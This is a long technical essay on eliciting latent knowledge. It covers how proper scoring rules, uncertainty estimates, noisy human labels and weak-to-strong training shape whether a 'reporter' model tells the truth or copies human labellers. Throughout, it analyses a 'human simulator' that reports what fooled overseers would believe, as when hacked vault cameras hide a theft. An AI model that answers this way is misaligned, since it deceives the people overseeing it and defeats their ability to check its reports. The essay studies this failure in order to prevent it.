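The one-belief design allows training in foresight instead, where the reporter reads the forecast and states a probability, and the loss compares that probability with what people see later. If events the predictor gives a 90% chance happen only 70% of the time, a strictly proper loss favours answering 70%, provided that the labels are right. The reporter can become better calibrated than the predictor, but it no longer reports what the predictor believes. The choice depends on whether the owner wants to know the odds or what the predictor has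 worked out.

Training in foresight also requires people to choose the questions before they know the outcome. Suppose 100 plans look alike in advance. Thieves take the diamond in 30 of them, always in plain view, so people are sure of every theft. The diamond stays safe in the other 70, but people are sure of that in only 35. If they label only the cases they are sure of, 30 of the 65 labelled cases are thefts, and the reporter learns to state a 46% chance of theft when the true chance is 30%.

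### Chance and ignorance

A predictor might give a coin a 50% chance of heads either because it knows the coin is fair or because it can't distinguish coins that favour heads from coins that favour tails. Johnson and colleagues use this example to separate chance in the world (aleatoric uncertainty) from a model's lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty).

The difference doesn't matter for a bet on one toss, but it matters to an owner who wants to use the same plan in 100 vaults. If each vault has an independent 10% chance of failing, the owner will usually lose between 4 and 16 diamonds. If there is a 10% chance that the plan has a flaw that defeats it everywhere, the owner will lose either none or all 100. A calibrated reporter would state a 10% chance of theft for each diamond in both situations. The owner could learn much by testing the plan on one vault beforehand in the second situation,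 but not in the first.

The reporter might try to convey this by stating a probability distribution over the unknown chance. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, asked whether any loss could reward honesty about such a distribution when it compares the report with a single outcome. They concluded that there seems to be none. For yes-or-no questions, a short calculation shows why. Suppose the reporter's belief about the unknown chance has the mean m. The outcome will be yes with probability m, so if the reporter states the distribution R, its expected loss is

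m × L(R, yes) + (1 − m) × L(R, no).

A report's expected loss depends on the predictor's belief only through the mean of that belief. A predictor who is certain that a coin is fair has a mean of 50% for heads, and so does one who thinks the coin is equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance of heads. Every report therefore has the same expected loss under either belief, so no loss can make one report uniquely best for the fair coin and a different one uniquely best for the unknown coin.

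Researchers have proposed such losses anyway. One kind, which Bengs and colleagues describe, averages an ordinary loss over the reported distribution and adds a penalty, weighted by a number λ, for departing from a flat distribution. With Brier loss, the average equals the loss of the distribution's mean plus its variance, so without the penalty the reporter would do best by reporting no uncertainty about the chance. The penalty spreads the distribution out, but the amount of spread depends on λ, not on how much the reporter knows.

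Comparing several models is another common way to measure ignorance, and it can also mislead. *Neural uncertainty estimation review article (for alignment)* gives the example of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. A dozen models that must each bet on heads or tails will all bet on heads, and their agreement looks like certainty about the toss. Models that state probabilities would avoid this, but they can still agree on a wrong number. Johnson and colleagues trained an ensemble on data with a pattern that its members could not fit, and the members all made nearly the same mistake.

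Their own method avoids the obstacle by using two outcomes per question. They train a model with log loss to predict two independent answers from the same real process, and give it the first answer as input when it predicts the second. If a coin is known to be fair, the result of one toss doesn't help predict the next. Suppose instead that the coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and the model has no information about which. It should give the first toss a 50% chance of heads and, if that toss lands heads, give the second 82%, by the same arithmetic as in the vault example. The probability of two heads is then 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41, compared with 0.25 for a fair coin. The difference, 0.16, is the variance of the coin's unknown chance of heads. Its square root, 0.4, is the distance of both 10% and 90% from 50%.

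Johnson and colleagues prove that this works in general. A model calibrated on pairs of answers also gives the correct variance of the true probabilities around its own, across the cases it can't tell apart. They call this property second-order calibration. On photographs that people label differently, their variance estimates were well calibrated and better than those of several existing methods. In artificial language and navigation tasks, tests based on the pairs reliably picked out false statements and unsafe actions, although the training data contained none.

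With the SmartVault, the second answer is hard to get. Johnson and colleagues suggest asking two randomly chosen experts, which suits a model that imitates how experts answer. But the owner wants to know what happens to the diamond, and two people who watch the same footage label the same event twice. If both label it correctly, their answers agree whatever the odds were beforehand. A model trained on such pairs would learn that the first label determines the second. For a fair coin, its estimate of the variance due to its own ignorance would be 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, the largest possible, even though the outcome is pure chance.

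Two worlds sampled from the predictor's forecast are no substitute either, because they are independent draws from the predictor's own belief, so the variance would always come out as zero. A usable pair needs two runs of the same plan in which everything that determines the odds stays the same and only chance differs. A simulator can provide such a pair, but a real burglary can't because it happens only once.

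The reporter can sometimes reveal the predictor's ignorance without stating a distribution over probabilities. If the predictor is unsure about the 100 vaults because the plan may have a flaw, then its model of the world includes that possible flaw. The owner can ask, "Does this plan have a flaw that would defeat it everywhere?" If the reporter honestly answers 10%, the owner learns that either all the thefts would happen or none would. An ordinary proper loss can score that answer whenever people can find out whether the flaw exists.

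### Learning the spread from a crowd

Human forecasts can also supply information that single outcomes lack. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a "Beta-Bernoulli calibrator" for language models that forecast public events. A language model first states a probability. A second model, with about a billion parameters, takes the question and this probability and outputs a distribution over the event's unknown chance. The distribution is a mixture of five beta distributions, which are curves between 0 and 1 whose centre and width are set by two parameters. The mean is the corrected forecast, and the variance is meant to measure ignorance.

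Dai and colleagues show that, if the calibrator learns only from outcomes, its loss exactly equals log loss on the mean. For example, a beta distribution with parameters 30 and 20 has the same loss as one with parameters 3 and 2 because both have a mean of 60%, although their standard deviations are 7 and 20 percentage points.

Dai and colleagues ran a test with 30,000 artificial questions whose distributions were known. A small network trained on one outcome per question learned approximately the right means but not the right shapes. Where the true parameters were 50 and 10, it gave 1.4 and 0.4. They attribute the wrong shapes to limited data, but more questions with one outcome each would not help, because the loss does not depend on the shape.

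They therefore added a second loss term, which measures how far the calibrator's distribution is from a histogram of human forecasts. Their 11,355 questions came from Metaculus, where people submit probabilities, and Polymarket, where they trade contracts on events. The Metaculus histogram shows how much forecasters disagreed, whereas the Polymarket histogram shows how the price moved over time.

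Dai and colleagues trained the calibrator on questions resolved before April 2025 and tested it on 1,614 questions resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. The table shows results for forecasts by Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, and includes Platt scaling, which corrects every forecast with the same two-parameter S-shaped curve. Calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

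| Forecast | Brier loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 alone | 0.146 | 0.104 |
| With Platt scaling | 0.129 | 0.034 |
| With the calibrator, outcomes only | 0.128 | 0.036 |
| With the calibrator, outcomes and human forecasts | 0.125 | 0.027 |
| Average human forecast | 0.061 | 0.055 |

Platt scaling alone achieves most of the improvement. Adding human forecasts lowered the Brier loss for all seven language models that Dai and colleagues tried, but only by 0.001 to 0.003, about as much as results varied between training runs. The test is also easier than it looks, because about 83% of its questions resolved to no. A forecaster that always stated 17% would have had a Brier loss of 0.141, lower than that of Claude Sonnet 4 alone.

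The calibrator did better than Platt scaling on 3,208 questions from a third platform, Kalshi. For forecasts by the model Qwen3-32B, it lowered the calibration error from 0.097 to 0.059, while Platt scaling raised it to 0.148.

Dai and colleagues also found that forecasts to which the calibrator gave a larger variance had higher Brier losses, whereas the confidence that the language models stated in words was only loosely related to their errors. But some of this relationship between variance and loss would appear even if the calibrator had learned nothing about when the predictor does not know, because both tend to be larger for forecasts near 50%. The variance of a beta distribution with mean m is m(1 − m) divided by a number that depends on how concentrated the distribution is, and m(1 − m) is also the expected Brier loss of a calibrated forecast.

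A more serious drawback of using this method for a reporter is that the histogram measures how much people disagree, which may have little to do with how much the predictor knows. If a thief has hacked the camera and the screen shows a diamond, people may all be confident that the diamond is safe. The calibrator would then learn a narrow distribution around the wrong answer.

The human forecasts also affect the mean. When Dai and colleagues moved all the human forecasts in the training data halfway towards 50%, the Brier loss for Claude Sonnet 4's corrected forecasts rose from 0.126 to 0.157, which is worse than with no correction. Log loss on outcomes is strictly proper, but with the human term added, a wrong probability can have the lowest total loss wherever the crowd is wrong.

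## What does the loss reward when the labels come from fallible people?

A strictly proper loss trains the reporter to state the share of similar cases labelled yes. If people wrote the labels, that share is how often people answer yes, which may differ from how often yes is correct.

Let q be the probability that the true answer is yes, given everything the reporter reads about a case, and let h be the probability that a person labels the case yes. The expected log loss against the labels is the earlier expression with h in place of q, so its minimum is at p = h. A reporter that states the true probability q exceeds that minimum by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two probabilities:

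h ln(h/q) + (1 − h) ln((1 − h)/(1 − q)).

The average of this quantity over all cases is the extra expected loss from telling the truth. Under Brier loss, the extra loss for one kind of case is (q − h)². Olmin and Lindsten (2021) state in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* that the predictions of a flexible model trained with any strictly proper loss on noisy labels will, given enough data, approach the probability of the noisy label.

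Checking the reporter against fresh human labels of the same kind will not expose the problem. A reporter that states h will look perfectly calibrated on them, and one that states q will look miscalibrated wherever q differs from h.

### Mistakes nobody can predict

Suppose people label a true no as yes with probability a, and a true yes as no with probability b, whatever else is going on in the case. Then

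h = (1 − a − b)q + a,

a relation that *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) also derives. If 2% of labels flip in each direction and the true chance that a diamond is safe is 0.99, then h = 0.96 × 0.99 + 0.02 = 0.9704. A reporter that states 0.99 pays about 0.013 nats more than one that states 0.9704 (a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). Under Brier loss it pays only 0.0004 more.

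The optimal reports now range from 2% to 98%, however certain the predictor is. This seriously distorts the decision of the owner whose guard costs 2% of the diamond's value. A plan with a 1% chance of theft gets a report of 2.96%, so the owner hires a guard who isn't worth the fee. The owner would hire the guard for every plan that carries any risk.

Flipping both labels at the same rate doesn't affect an owner who only needs to know which answer is more likely, because h stays on the same side of 50% as q. Olmin and Lindsten prove that this holds even when the flip rate varies from case to case, as long as it stays below a half. They also prove that the noisy probabilities are less certain than the true ones and are not calibrated. In their example, a small network trained with a fifth of its labels flipped was right on 98.4% of clean test cases, compared with 99.2% for a network trained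 on clean labels. Its stated probabilities, however, were clearly less certain.

If people make one kind of labeling error more often than the other, the more likely label can also differ from the more likely truth. For example, if they miss 30% of thefts and wrongly report a theft in 2% of the cases where the diamond is safe, a diamond with a 35% chance of being safe will be labeled "safe" 54% of the time.

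Researchers have designed losses whose best report stays the same when labels flip at random. Most of these are symmetric, meaning that the loss for yes and the loss for no add up to a constant. Absolute error is an example, since (1 − p) + p = 1. If labels flip with probability e < 1/2, its expected value becomes (1 − 2e) times the old one plus e, so the same report still minimizes it. But that report was 0 or 1 even without the flips. Olmin and Lindsten prove that a loss with this kind of robustness is never strictly proper. Under a strictly proper loss, the only best report is h, the probability that the label is yes, so the best report has to change when flips change h.

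### Mistakes the reporter can learn

Random flips raise every reporter's loss, and a human simulator can predict them no better than a direct translator can. Suppose instead that people label 1,000 cases and get 20 wrong, all of them cases where a thief hacked the camera and took the diamond. The error rate is again 2%. A direct translator that assigns 99% probability to the right answer has a log loss of 4.6 on each of the 20, because people labeled the diamond safe. A human simulator that assigns 99% to the person's answer has a loss of 0.01. Their losses are equal on the other 980 cases. Averaged over all 1,000 cases, the simulator's loss is 0.092 nats lower, a gap about seven times as large as the loss that random flips added for the truthful reporter.

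The direct translator can't recover much of this by adjusting its numbers. Say 200 of the 1,000 cases are lost diamonds, 180 of them stolen in plain view, and people labelled the other 20 "safe". The translator gives all 200 a 1% chance of being safe, and raising that to 10% minimises its log loss on them. Its total loss on the lost diamonds then falls from 94 to 65, while the simulator's is 2. The adjustment also makes the translator less accurate about diamonds that the predictor represents as gone.

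Whether an error counts as random therefore depends on what the reporter can read. If people make more mistakes when the picture is dark, and the latent state records the lighting, a reporter can learn the pattern. Christiano and colleagues conclude that, in some sense, learning the direct translator requires labels with no systematic error, since a human simulator can copy any such error and get a lower loss than the translator does.

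Christiano and colleagues nonetheless treat data errors as a secondary problem. They argue that training could produce a human simulator even from perfect labels, and that a method that favoured the direct translator on perfect labels should also tolerate a few wrong ones. They contrast this with the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, who expected that, for a sufficiently powerful system, the best predictor of the labels would always model the person who gives them. They regard this as a disagreement about which difficulty to work on first. For a strictly proper loss with unlimited data, the derivation of h supports Yudkowsky's prediction wherever people err systematically. In practice, how many wrong labels it takes for training to produce the human simulator instead of the direct translator depends on what else the training favours.

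### Correcting for known error rates

If a and b are known and errors are random, there is an easy way to keep the loss proper. The reporter states p, a fixed formula converts it to (1 − a − b)p + a, and the log loss compares the result with the human label. The converted number has the lowest loss when it equals h, which happens only when p equals q. (This fails if a + b = 1, because the label then carries no information.)

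Liu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, change the loss instead of the report. They wanted to pay forecasters for accuracy when nobody knows the true outcomes. Written as losses, their correction is

R(p, labelled yes) = [(1 − a)L(p, yes) − bL(p, no)] / (1 − a − b)

R(p, labelled no) = [(1 − b)L(p, no) − aL(p, yes)] / (1 − a − b).

When the truth is yes, the label is yes with probability 1 − b and no with probability b. If we weight the two lines of R by these probabilities, the L(p, no) terms cancel, leaving L(p, yes). Similarly, when the truth is no, the weighted sum is L(p, no). The reporter's average loss is therefore the same as if we scored it against the truth, and R is strictly proper if L is.

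With log loss corrected for 2% label flips, a report of 99% gets a loss of −0.086 if the label is yes and 4.70 if it is no. When the truth is yes, these average 0.010, which is the ordinary log loss for a 99% report with a correct label. As the reported probability approaches 1, the corrected loss for a yes label falls without limit, so a reporter that finds a group of training cases all labelled yes can drive its training loss towards minus infinity by pushing its reports on them towards 100%. One can prevent this by keeping reports away from 0 and 1, or by using Brier loss, which stays bounded after the correction.

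The correction also makes the loss noisier. Liu and colleagues show that the corrected loss has 1/(1 − a − b)² times the variance of the uncorrected loss on the same labels. If people are wrong 2% of the time in both directions, the factor is 1.09. If they are wrong 40% of the time, it is 25, and the owner needs about 25 times as many labels for an equally precise average.

The proof of strict properness assumes that, once the truth is fixed, the label is independent of what the reporter reads. Hacked cameras violate this assumption. In the example with 200 lost diamonds, people label 10% of them "safe", so a = 0.1 and b = 0. The correction then treats a "safe" label as a full yes and a "gone" label as slightly less than a no. If a reporter can recognise the hacked cases, its lowest loss on them still comes from stating 100%, because all their labels are "safe". For those cases alone, a =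 1, so 1 − a − b is zero, and no formula can recover the truth because the labels would be the same whether or not the diamond was there.

*Peer Loss Functions* (2019) proposes a loss meant to work without known error rates. It scores a report against its own label and then subtracts a multiple of the loss for a report paired with the label of a different, randomly chosen case. The paper proves that this loss leads to good yes-or-no decisions, which is a weaker guarantee than properness. For example, if people say yes to 70% of one group of cases and 50% of all cases, and the multiple is one half, the report with the lowest loss for that group is 90%. A correctly chosen multiple would correct for the flipped labels in this example, but choosing it requires knowing the error rate.

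### Estimating the error rates from several people

Comparing several people's answers to the same questions can show how often each person is wrong. If two people are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they agree on 82% of the cases. Conversely, 82% agreement suggests a 10% error rate if both people are equally accurate and equally likely to err in either direction. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, estimate error rates without those last two assumptions. Their method works with three people, or with two if the cases fall into groups with different shares of true yeses. It also needs an assumption that settles which label means yes, such as that a designated person says yes more often when the true answer is yes than when it is no.

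They then use the estimated rates to correct the labels and recalibrate an existing predictor. To test this, they trained ordinary classifiers on four tabular datasets and had two to four error-prone simulated annotators label more cases. One recalibration method grouped the cases by stated probability and replaced the probabilities in each group with the group's average label. The table gives the calibration error against the true labels, in percentage points.

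| Data set | No recalibration | Recalibrated on raw labels | Recalibrated on corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 6.6 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| CreditDefault | 8.4 | 9.1 | 1.5 |
| HMDA | 6.4 | 11.4 | 0.8 |
| MEPS | 10.7 | 10.6 | 2.4 |

Recalibrating on the raw labels made three of the four worse and barely changed the last. An owner following the usual advice to recalibrate on held-out labels could thus damage a reporter that was closer to the truth. Corrected labels helped a great deal here, but the simulated errors were random by design. Correction also did not help every method. Fitting a one-parameter curve by corrected log loss raised the error on MEPS to 12.1.

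Hanada and Futami also tried photographs that had each been labelled by three people, whose mistakes may not have been independent. Recalibrating on the people's average answers improved calibration against those answers but worsened it against the reference labels. Correction reversed both changes. The photographs showed animals and vehicles, which people mostly recognise. But two people who watch the same hacked footage will agree for the wrong reason, and their agreement would count as accuracy in the estimate.

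Liu and colleagues rely on a similar independence to estimate error rates from forecasters' own reports. In 14 sets of real forecasts, their scores reflected true accuracy better than other methods that don't use the outcomes. They note that if people can use shared side information to coordinate their answers, no scoring method can elicit the truth without access to it. Misleading footage gives every labeller the same side information, even if nobody intends to coordinate.

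### Disagreement and doubt

A reporter trained on many people's labels gives the share who say yes, which can differ from the probability that yes is the true answer even when the people's mistakes are independent. Suppose the diamond is equally likely to be safe or gone, and each of three people is right 90% of the time. If two say "safe" and one says "gone", the share who say "safe" is 67%. But the probability that the diamond is safe is 90%, because the "gone" answer cancels one "safe" answer and leaves one answer that is right 90% of the time.

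People can also disagree when the facts are certain. If a thief is holding the diamond inside a locked vault, some people would call it safe and others wouldn't. A report of 70% would then describe how people use the word "safe", and no later event could show whether it was right. Christiano and colleagues avoid this by asking only questions with an unambiguous answer. Hanada and Futami distinguish methods that model the spread of annotators' judgments from their own, which assumes a single true answer behind the labels.

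### Forgiving losses, critics and second looks

Christiano and colleagues proposed several remedies for data errors but did not test them. The forgiving loss described earlier penalises an answer only if it is unambiguously worse than an alternative, so a human simulator gains no advantage by copying arbitrary choices such as wording. But it isn't a proper loss for probabilities. Suppose a person calls an answer unambiguously worse only if it gave less than 1% to what happened and the alternative gave it a substantial chance. A reporter that honestly states 99.5% will sometimes be penalised, while one that states 90% never will. The loss therefore rewards hedging, and it treats all reports between 1% and 99% alike.

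Another proposal is to train AI critics that point out how a person's answer could be wrong. If a critic's caveat leaves the person unsure, the person gives no label. Christiano and colleagues hope the remaining labels could be wrong as rarely as once in a billion. They think the critic's task is relatively easy for an AI that can predict both the truth and what people will conclude. They acknowledge that a sophisticated critic might make people doubt anything, but hope methods such as debate between AI systems would guard against this.

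Critics affect which cases the loss covers but leave the loss itself unchanged. If they persuade people to withdraw 18 of the 20 wrong labels in the hacked-camera example, the other two cases are still labelled "safe", so a reporter still minimizes its loss on such cases by stating 100%. The simulator's total advantage falls from 92 nats to 9. If people withdraw all 20 labels, the two reporters tie again. The direct translator gains an advantage only if people relabel the cases "gone".

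Withdrawn labels can also bias the reported frequencies, as labelling only the sure cases did for the 100 plans in the previous section. In general, if people label a share k₁ of the true yeses and a share k₀ of the true noes, correctly in both cases, then

reported odds = true odds × k₁/k₀.

The bias can also make a risk look smaller than it is. Suppose a kind of plan keeps the diamond safe 90% of the time, and people are confident enough to label 95% of the safe cases but only half of the thefts. The odds of safety among labelled cases are then 17.1 instead of 9, so the best report is 94.5%, which puts the risk of theft at 5.5% when it is really 10%. There is no bias if people label both outcomes equally often among cases that look the same to the reporter. Otherwise, weighting each labelled yes by 1/k₁ and each labelled no by 1/k₀ restores the true odds, where k₁ and k₀ are the shares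 of yes and no cases that people label. One could estimate these shares by establishing the truth in a random sample of cases, however much effort that takes. Weighting can't correct the bias if people never label one of the outcomes.

A third proposal is to recheck surprising labels. If 1,000 diamonds each have a 99% chance of being safe and 2% of labels are flipped at random, about 30 diamonds will be labelled "gone", of which 20 are mistakes and 10 are real losses. Throwing out all 30 would ruin calibration. Carefully rechecking them, which is 3% of the labels, would correct the 20 mistakes and bring the share labelled "safe" to almost exactly 99%.

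Rechecking labels that the reporter considered unlikely works less well for systematic errors, because a reporter that has learned to copy those errors gives them high probability. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest finding situations outside the training data where the two reporters disagree, and tracing which training examples most affect the answers there. Influence functions can do this by estimating how a model would change if an example had less weight. Rechecking keeps the loss proper, but the second look has to use better information than the first, since a person who watches the hacked footage again will give the same answer.

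Fewer training examples would also mean fewer mistakes. If 10,000 examples were enough to train an honest reporter, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would be low enough. But Christiano and colleagues warn that ways of learning faster may favour the human simulator. For instance, the predictor may already contain a good model of human behaviour, and a reporter that shares the predictor's parameters could reuse that model.

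### Strong students of weak supervisors

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a capable model copies the mistakes of a less capable one that labels its training data. They intended this as an analogy for people supervising AI systems that know more than they do. They trained a small language model on correct answers, used it to label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. They also trained the larger model on correct answers to set a ceiling for its performance. Their measure, the performance gap recovered, is the share of the gap between the small model and this ceiling that the larger model closes when trained on the small model's labels. If the small model gets 60% right and the ceiling is 80%, a larger model that gets 70% right recovers half the gap.

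On 22 language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the gap. When predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. On chess puzzles, students with the weakest supervisors recovered almost none of it.

The students did copy some mistakes. Their rate of agreement with the supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy typically rose and then fell during training, even within the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised recovery on the language tasks by about 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires the true answers. Burns and colleagues expected that with unlimited data the student would imitate its supervisor perfectly and recover nothing, as the label-probability result implies.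 Yet larger students copied mistakes less often than smaller ones.

In further experiments on science questions, Burns and colleagues varied the kind of error while holding the error rate fixed. They trained linear classifiers on a language model's internal activations. When the supervisor used a subset of the student's own inputs, so that the student could imitate it exactly, the student hardly improved on it. When randomly flipped labels produced the same number of errors, the student became much more accurate than its labels. With both kinds of error together, the student averaged out the random errors but kept the learnable ones, so it ended up close to the supervisor as it was before the flips.

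In the most extreme test, each question included a sentence giving the supervisor's answer, so the model could easily copy it. Average recovery fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. Burns and colleagues note that future models may understand people well enough to copy them easily, which would make ordinary weak-to-strong results too optimistic.

Burns and colleagues had more success with an added loss term that strengthens the student's confidence in its own answers, including those that contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and largest student, median recovery on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. When the labels took no effort to copy, however, median recovery was only 4.6%. The term is also unsuitable for a reporter that states probabilities. Suppose the target is half the student's own answer, rounded to yes or no, and half the labels. If people label a group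 of questions yes 70% of the time and the student's answer rounds to yes, the loss is lowest when the student reports 85%. The recovery figures are based on accuracy, which can improve while the probabilities get worse.

Later work has mostly tried to explain why students surpass their supervisors. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove for simple models that a student can outperform its teacher by using stronger regularisation (a penalty that keeps the fit simple) or a penalty better suited to the task. A student can also learn the easy parts of a task from the teacher and rely on its own earlier training for the hard parts. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes earlier theories in which the student improves on the teacher because it can't fit the teacher's mistakes, and the improvement grows with the misfit between the two.

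*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists early stopping as another explanation, along with greater capacity and stronger regularisation. It then studies students trained to convergence on a limited number of teacher-labelled examples. In this setting, the number of examples matters, and when the student is larger than the teacher, its size matters too.

Several of these explanations depend on something that keeps the student from matching its labels: a penalty, an early stop, too few examples, or mistakes it can't represent. Calibration calls for the opposite, since Błasiok and colleagues expect a network to be calibrated once further training can't easily reduce its loss. But if people wrote the labels, such a network is calibrated to what people say. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives upper and lower bounds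 on the student's calibration error, which show that the main limits come from the supervisor and the training objective. The paper therefore recommends using a well-calibrated supervisor and not training the student for too long.

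## Which way of answering earns the lowest loss?

Under a strictly proper loss, the best report for a training case is the probability that a person labels it yes. The reporter has to compute its answer from the predictor's latent state, and some methods come closer to this probability than others. Besides the direct translator and the human simulator, two other reporters matter here. One reasons with human concepts, but better than any person could. The other uses the latent state as a source of random numbers to pick a story that a person would find plausible.

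### Two readings of the same grid

Christiano and colleagues write out the translator and the simulator as short programs for their Game of Life world. People in that world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block, and they explain these counts with a short list of objects. An object of type D, for example, has five live cells and moves diagonally, and a disorderly "Active" region emits one on 2% of steps. The predictor instead tracks individual cells. It starts from a probability distribution over grid histories that obey the rules, discards histories that contradict the counts so far, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

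Suppose someone asks how likely it is that a certain place contains a D at a certain time. The translator adds up P(w), the probability of history w, over the histories that contain the pattern of cells for a D:

translator's answer = sum of P(w) over the histories with the pattern.

The simulator works out which counts each history would produce. It then computes h(w), the probability of a D that a person would infer from those counts, and averages the results:

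simulator's answer = sum of P(w) × h(w) over all histories.

(In the printed program, the function for human inference starts from the predictor's prior beliefs. The surrounding text makes clear that it should start from a person's.)

Suppose the predictor gives 60% to histories with a D in the right place, 30% to histories in which some other pattern produces the same counts, and 10% to histories with different counts and nothing in that place. A person who saw the counts shared by the first two groups would be 95% sure of a D, and a person who saw different counts would rule it out. The translator answers 60%, and the simulator answers 0.9 × 95%, or 85.5%. If people interpreted the counts as well as the predictor does, they would be 60/90, or 67%, sure of a D when they saw the shared counts, and the simulator would also answer 60%, so in a forecast like this the two reporters differ only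 if people misread what they see.

### Informative cases and fooled cases

If the labels always came from the person whose reasoning the simulator copies, the translator could never have the lower loss. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then write the labels. Suppose the camera software has a hundred vulnerabilities that a person could find. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and bases a plan on number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds no sign that anyone has used them. The operator's label is correct, but a simulator of the observer can't predict it.

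We call this an informative case. Suppose the translator then gives one answer 90% and is right 90% of the time, while the simulator gives it 50%. In a fooled case, the operator is wrong about what happened. For example, a thief might have taken the diamond without anyone noticing, so the label is "safe". The translator gives that label 1%, and the simulator gives it 99%.

| Expected loss per case | Translator, log loss | Simulator, log loss | Translator, Brier loss | Simulator, Brier loss |
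|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative case | 0.325 | 0.693 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Fooled case | 4.605 | 0.010 | 0.980 | 0.0001 |

Under log loss, the translator's loss is 0.368 lower than the other reporter's in each informative case and 4.595 higher in each fooled case, so one fooled case offsets about 12.5 informative ones. Under Brier loss, the differences are 0.16 and 0.98, so one fooled case offsets about 6. Among the cases where the two reporters differ, the translator has the lower total loss if fewer than 7.4% are fooled cases under log loss, or fewer than 14% under Brier loss. In the previous section's example, hacked cameras fooled the labellers in 20 of 1,000 cases. The translator would need 250 informative cases to offset those 20 under log loss and 123 under Brier loss.

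The numbers depend on how sure the predictor is. If the translator were 99% sure in the informative cases, and right 99% of the time, one fooled case would cancel the gain from only about 7 of them under log loss and 4 under Brier loss. Restricting all reports to between 5% and 95% would also help, lowering the log loss figure from 12.5 to 8 at the original 90%. But the owner whose guard costs 2% of the diamond's value could then no longer tell a 1% risk of theft from a 5% risk.

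If half of the diamonds in the informative cases are safe, the simulator's answer of 50% is perfectly calibrated, like the base-rate reporter's answers. A calibration test on these cases would then not show that the translator's answers are better.

### Better reasoning with human concepts

The operator knows more than the observer but thinks in the same terms, so the observer could follow the plan if the operator explained it. Christiano and colleagues therefore describe a reporter that simulates an ideal observer, one who checks for all hundred vulnerabilities before answering. Such a reporter would find the traces of vulnerability 9 and predict the operator's label.

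No computer could check everything that people could think of. For example, an operator can encrypt a message in a moment, but an observer without the key might need longer than the age of the universe to recover it. The reporter, however, only has to make the best inference it can from the predicted footage. If the predictor correctly forecasts that a hacked camera will show a diamond, it must have identified the vulnerability that the operator used. Christiano and colleagues argue that a reporter making the best inference it can with human concepts would then find the vulnerability too. If the predictor missed it, the direct translator would also give the wrong answer.

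This best-inference reporter says 90% in the informative cases, just as the translator does, so it has the same loss of 0.325 (log) or 0.09 (Brier) there. In the fooled cases, it still agrees with the label, so its average loss is lower than the translator's if there is even one such case and equal if there are none.

More information lowers the expected value of a proper loss only if it changes the probability of the label. The predictor may know many things that people have no concepts for. People can't use that knowledge when they write labels, so it helps a reporter predict the labels only when it leads to something people can recognise. Christiano and colleagues give the example of an attack that exploits a fact about transistors to corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless. The translator would report the tampering, but the best-inference reporter would not. A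 human operator could find such an attack only by luck, and would then be as surprised by the result as any observer.

One response is to have AI assistants run experiments and explain the results until people know about the transistors as well. Christiano and colleagues doubt that these explanations would keep pace with the predictor, because training a network to predict something may take much less computation than training one to explain it. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why proteins fold as they do. If the explanations lag behind, the predictor will still represent some attacks that people can't understand. The reporter with the lowest loss could then be one that simulates people with all the assistance they had in training.

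Christiano and colleagues also consider searching directly for the change to people's model of the world that would most improve their predictions. The search might return a model that predicts very well but has no variable for "diamond" or "robber", so people who adopted it could no longer label the questions they cared about.

Adding sensors runs into a similar problem. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers a plan to install extra sensors that the predictor isn't trained to forecast and show their readings to the people who write the labels. A reporter could also predict these readings and answer as someone who had seen them all would. It could work out where the sensors are from what the owner did earlier, with little more computation than the original simulation. Some tampering might also leave no trace on any sensor. For example, an army of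 tiny machines could replace the objects in the room and imitate their response to every test, down to the sound and the yolk of a cracked egg.

A related contest entry proposed training on a series of increasingly careful human judgments, in the hope that the reporter would extrapolate from them to the truth. The Alignment Research Center replied that the reporter might extrapolate only to a somewhat more careful human than any in the series, in which case it would still miss any kinds of tampering that this human would miss.

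### What breaks a tie

A strictly proper loss fixes the best probability for each training case, but many procedures can produce the same probabilities there and different ones elsewhere. Which procedure the network learns then depends on what else the training favours, such as small weights. Christiano and colleagues look for a penalty that would tip this choice towards the direct translator. The reporter would then minimise

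average loss + λ × penalty,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The size of the loss matters as soon as the tie isn't exact, because the same λ makes the penalty count for more when the loss has a smaller range. With λ at 0.1, the value in their pseudocode, a penalty 2 units lower offsets an average loss 0.2 higher. If the penalty favoured the observer-level simulator by that much, the translator would win under log loss only if informative cases made up more than 54% of the training data, even if people were never fooled. Under Brier loss, no share would be large enough, since the translator gains only 0.16 per informative case.

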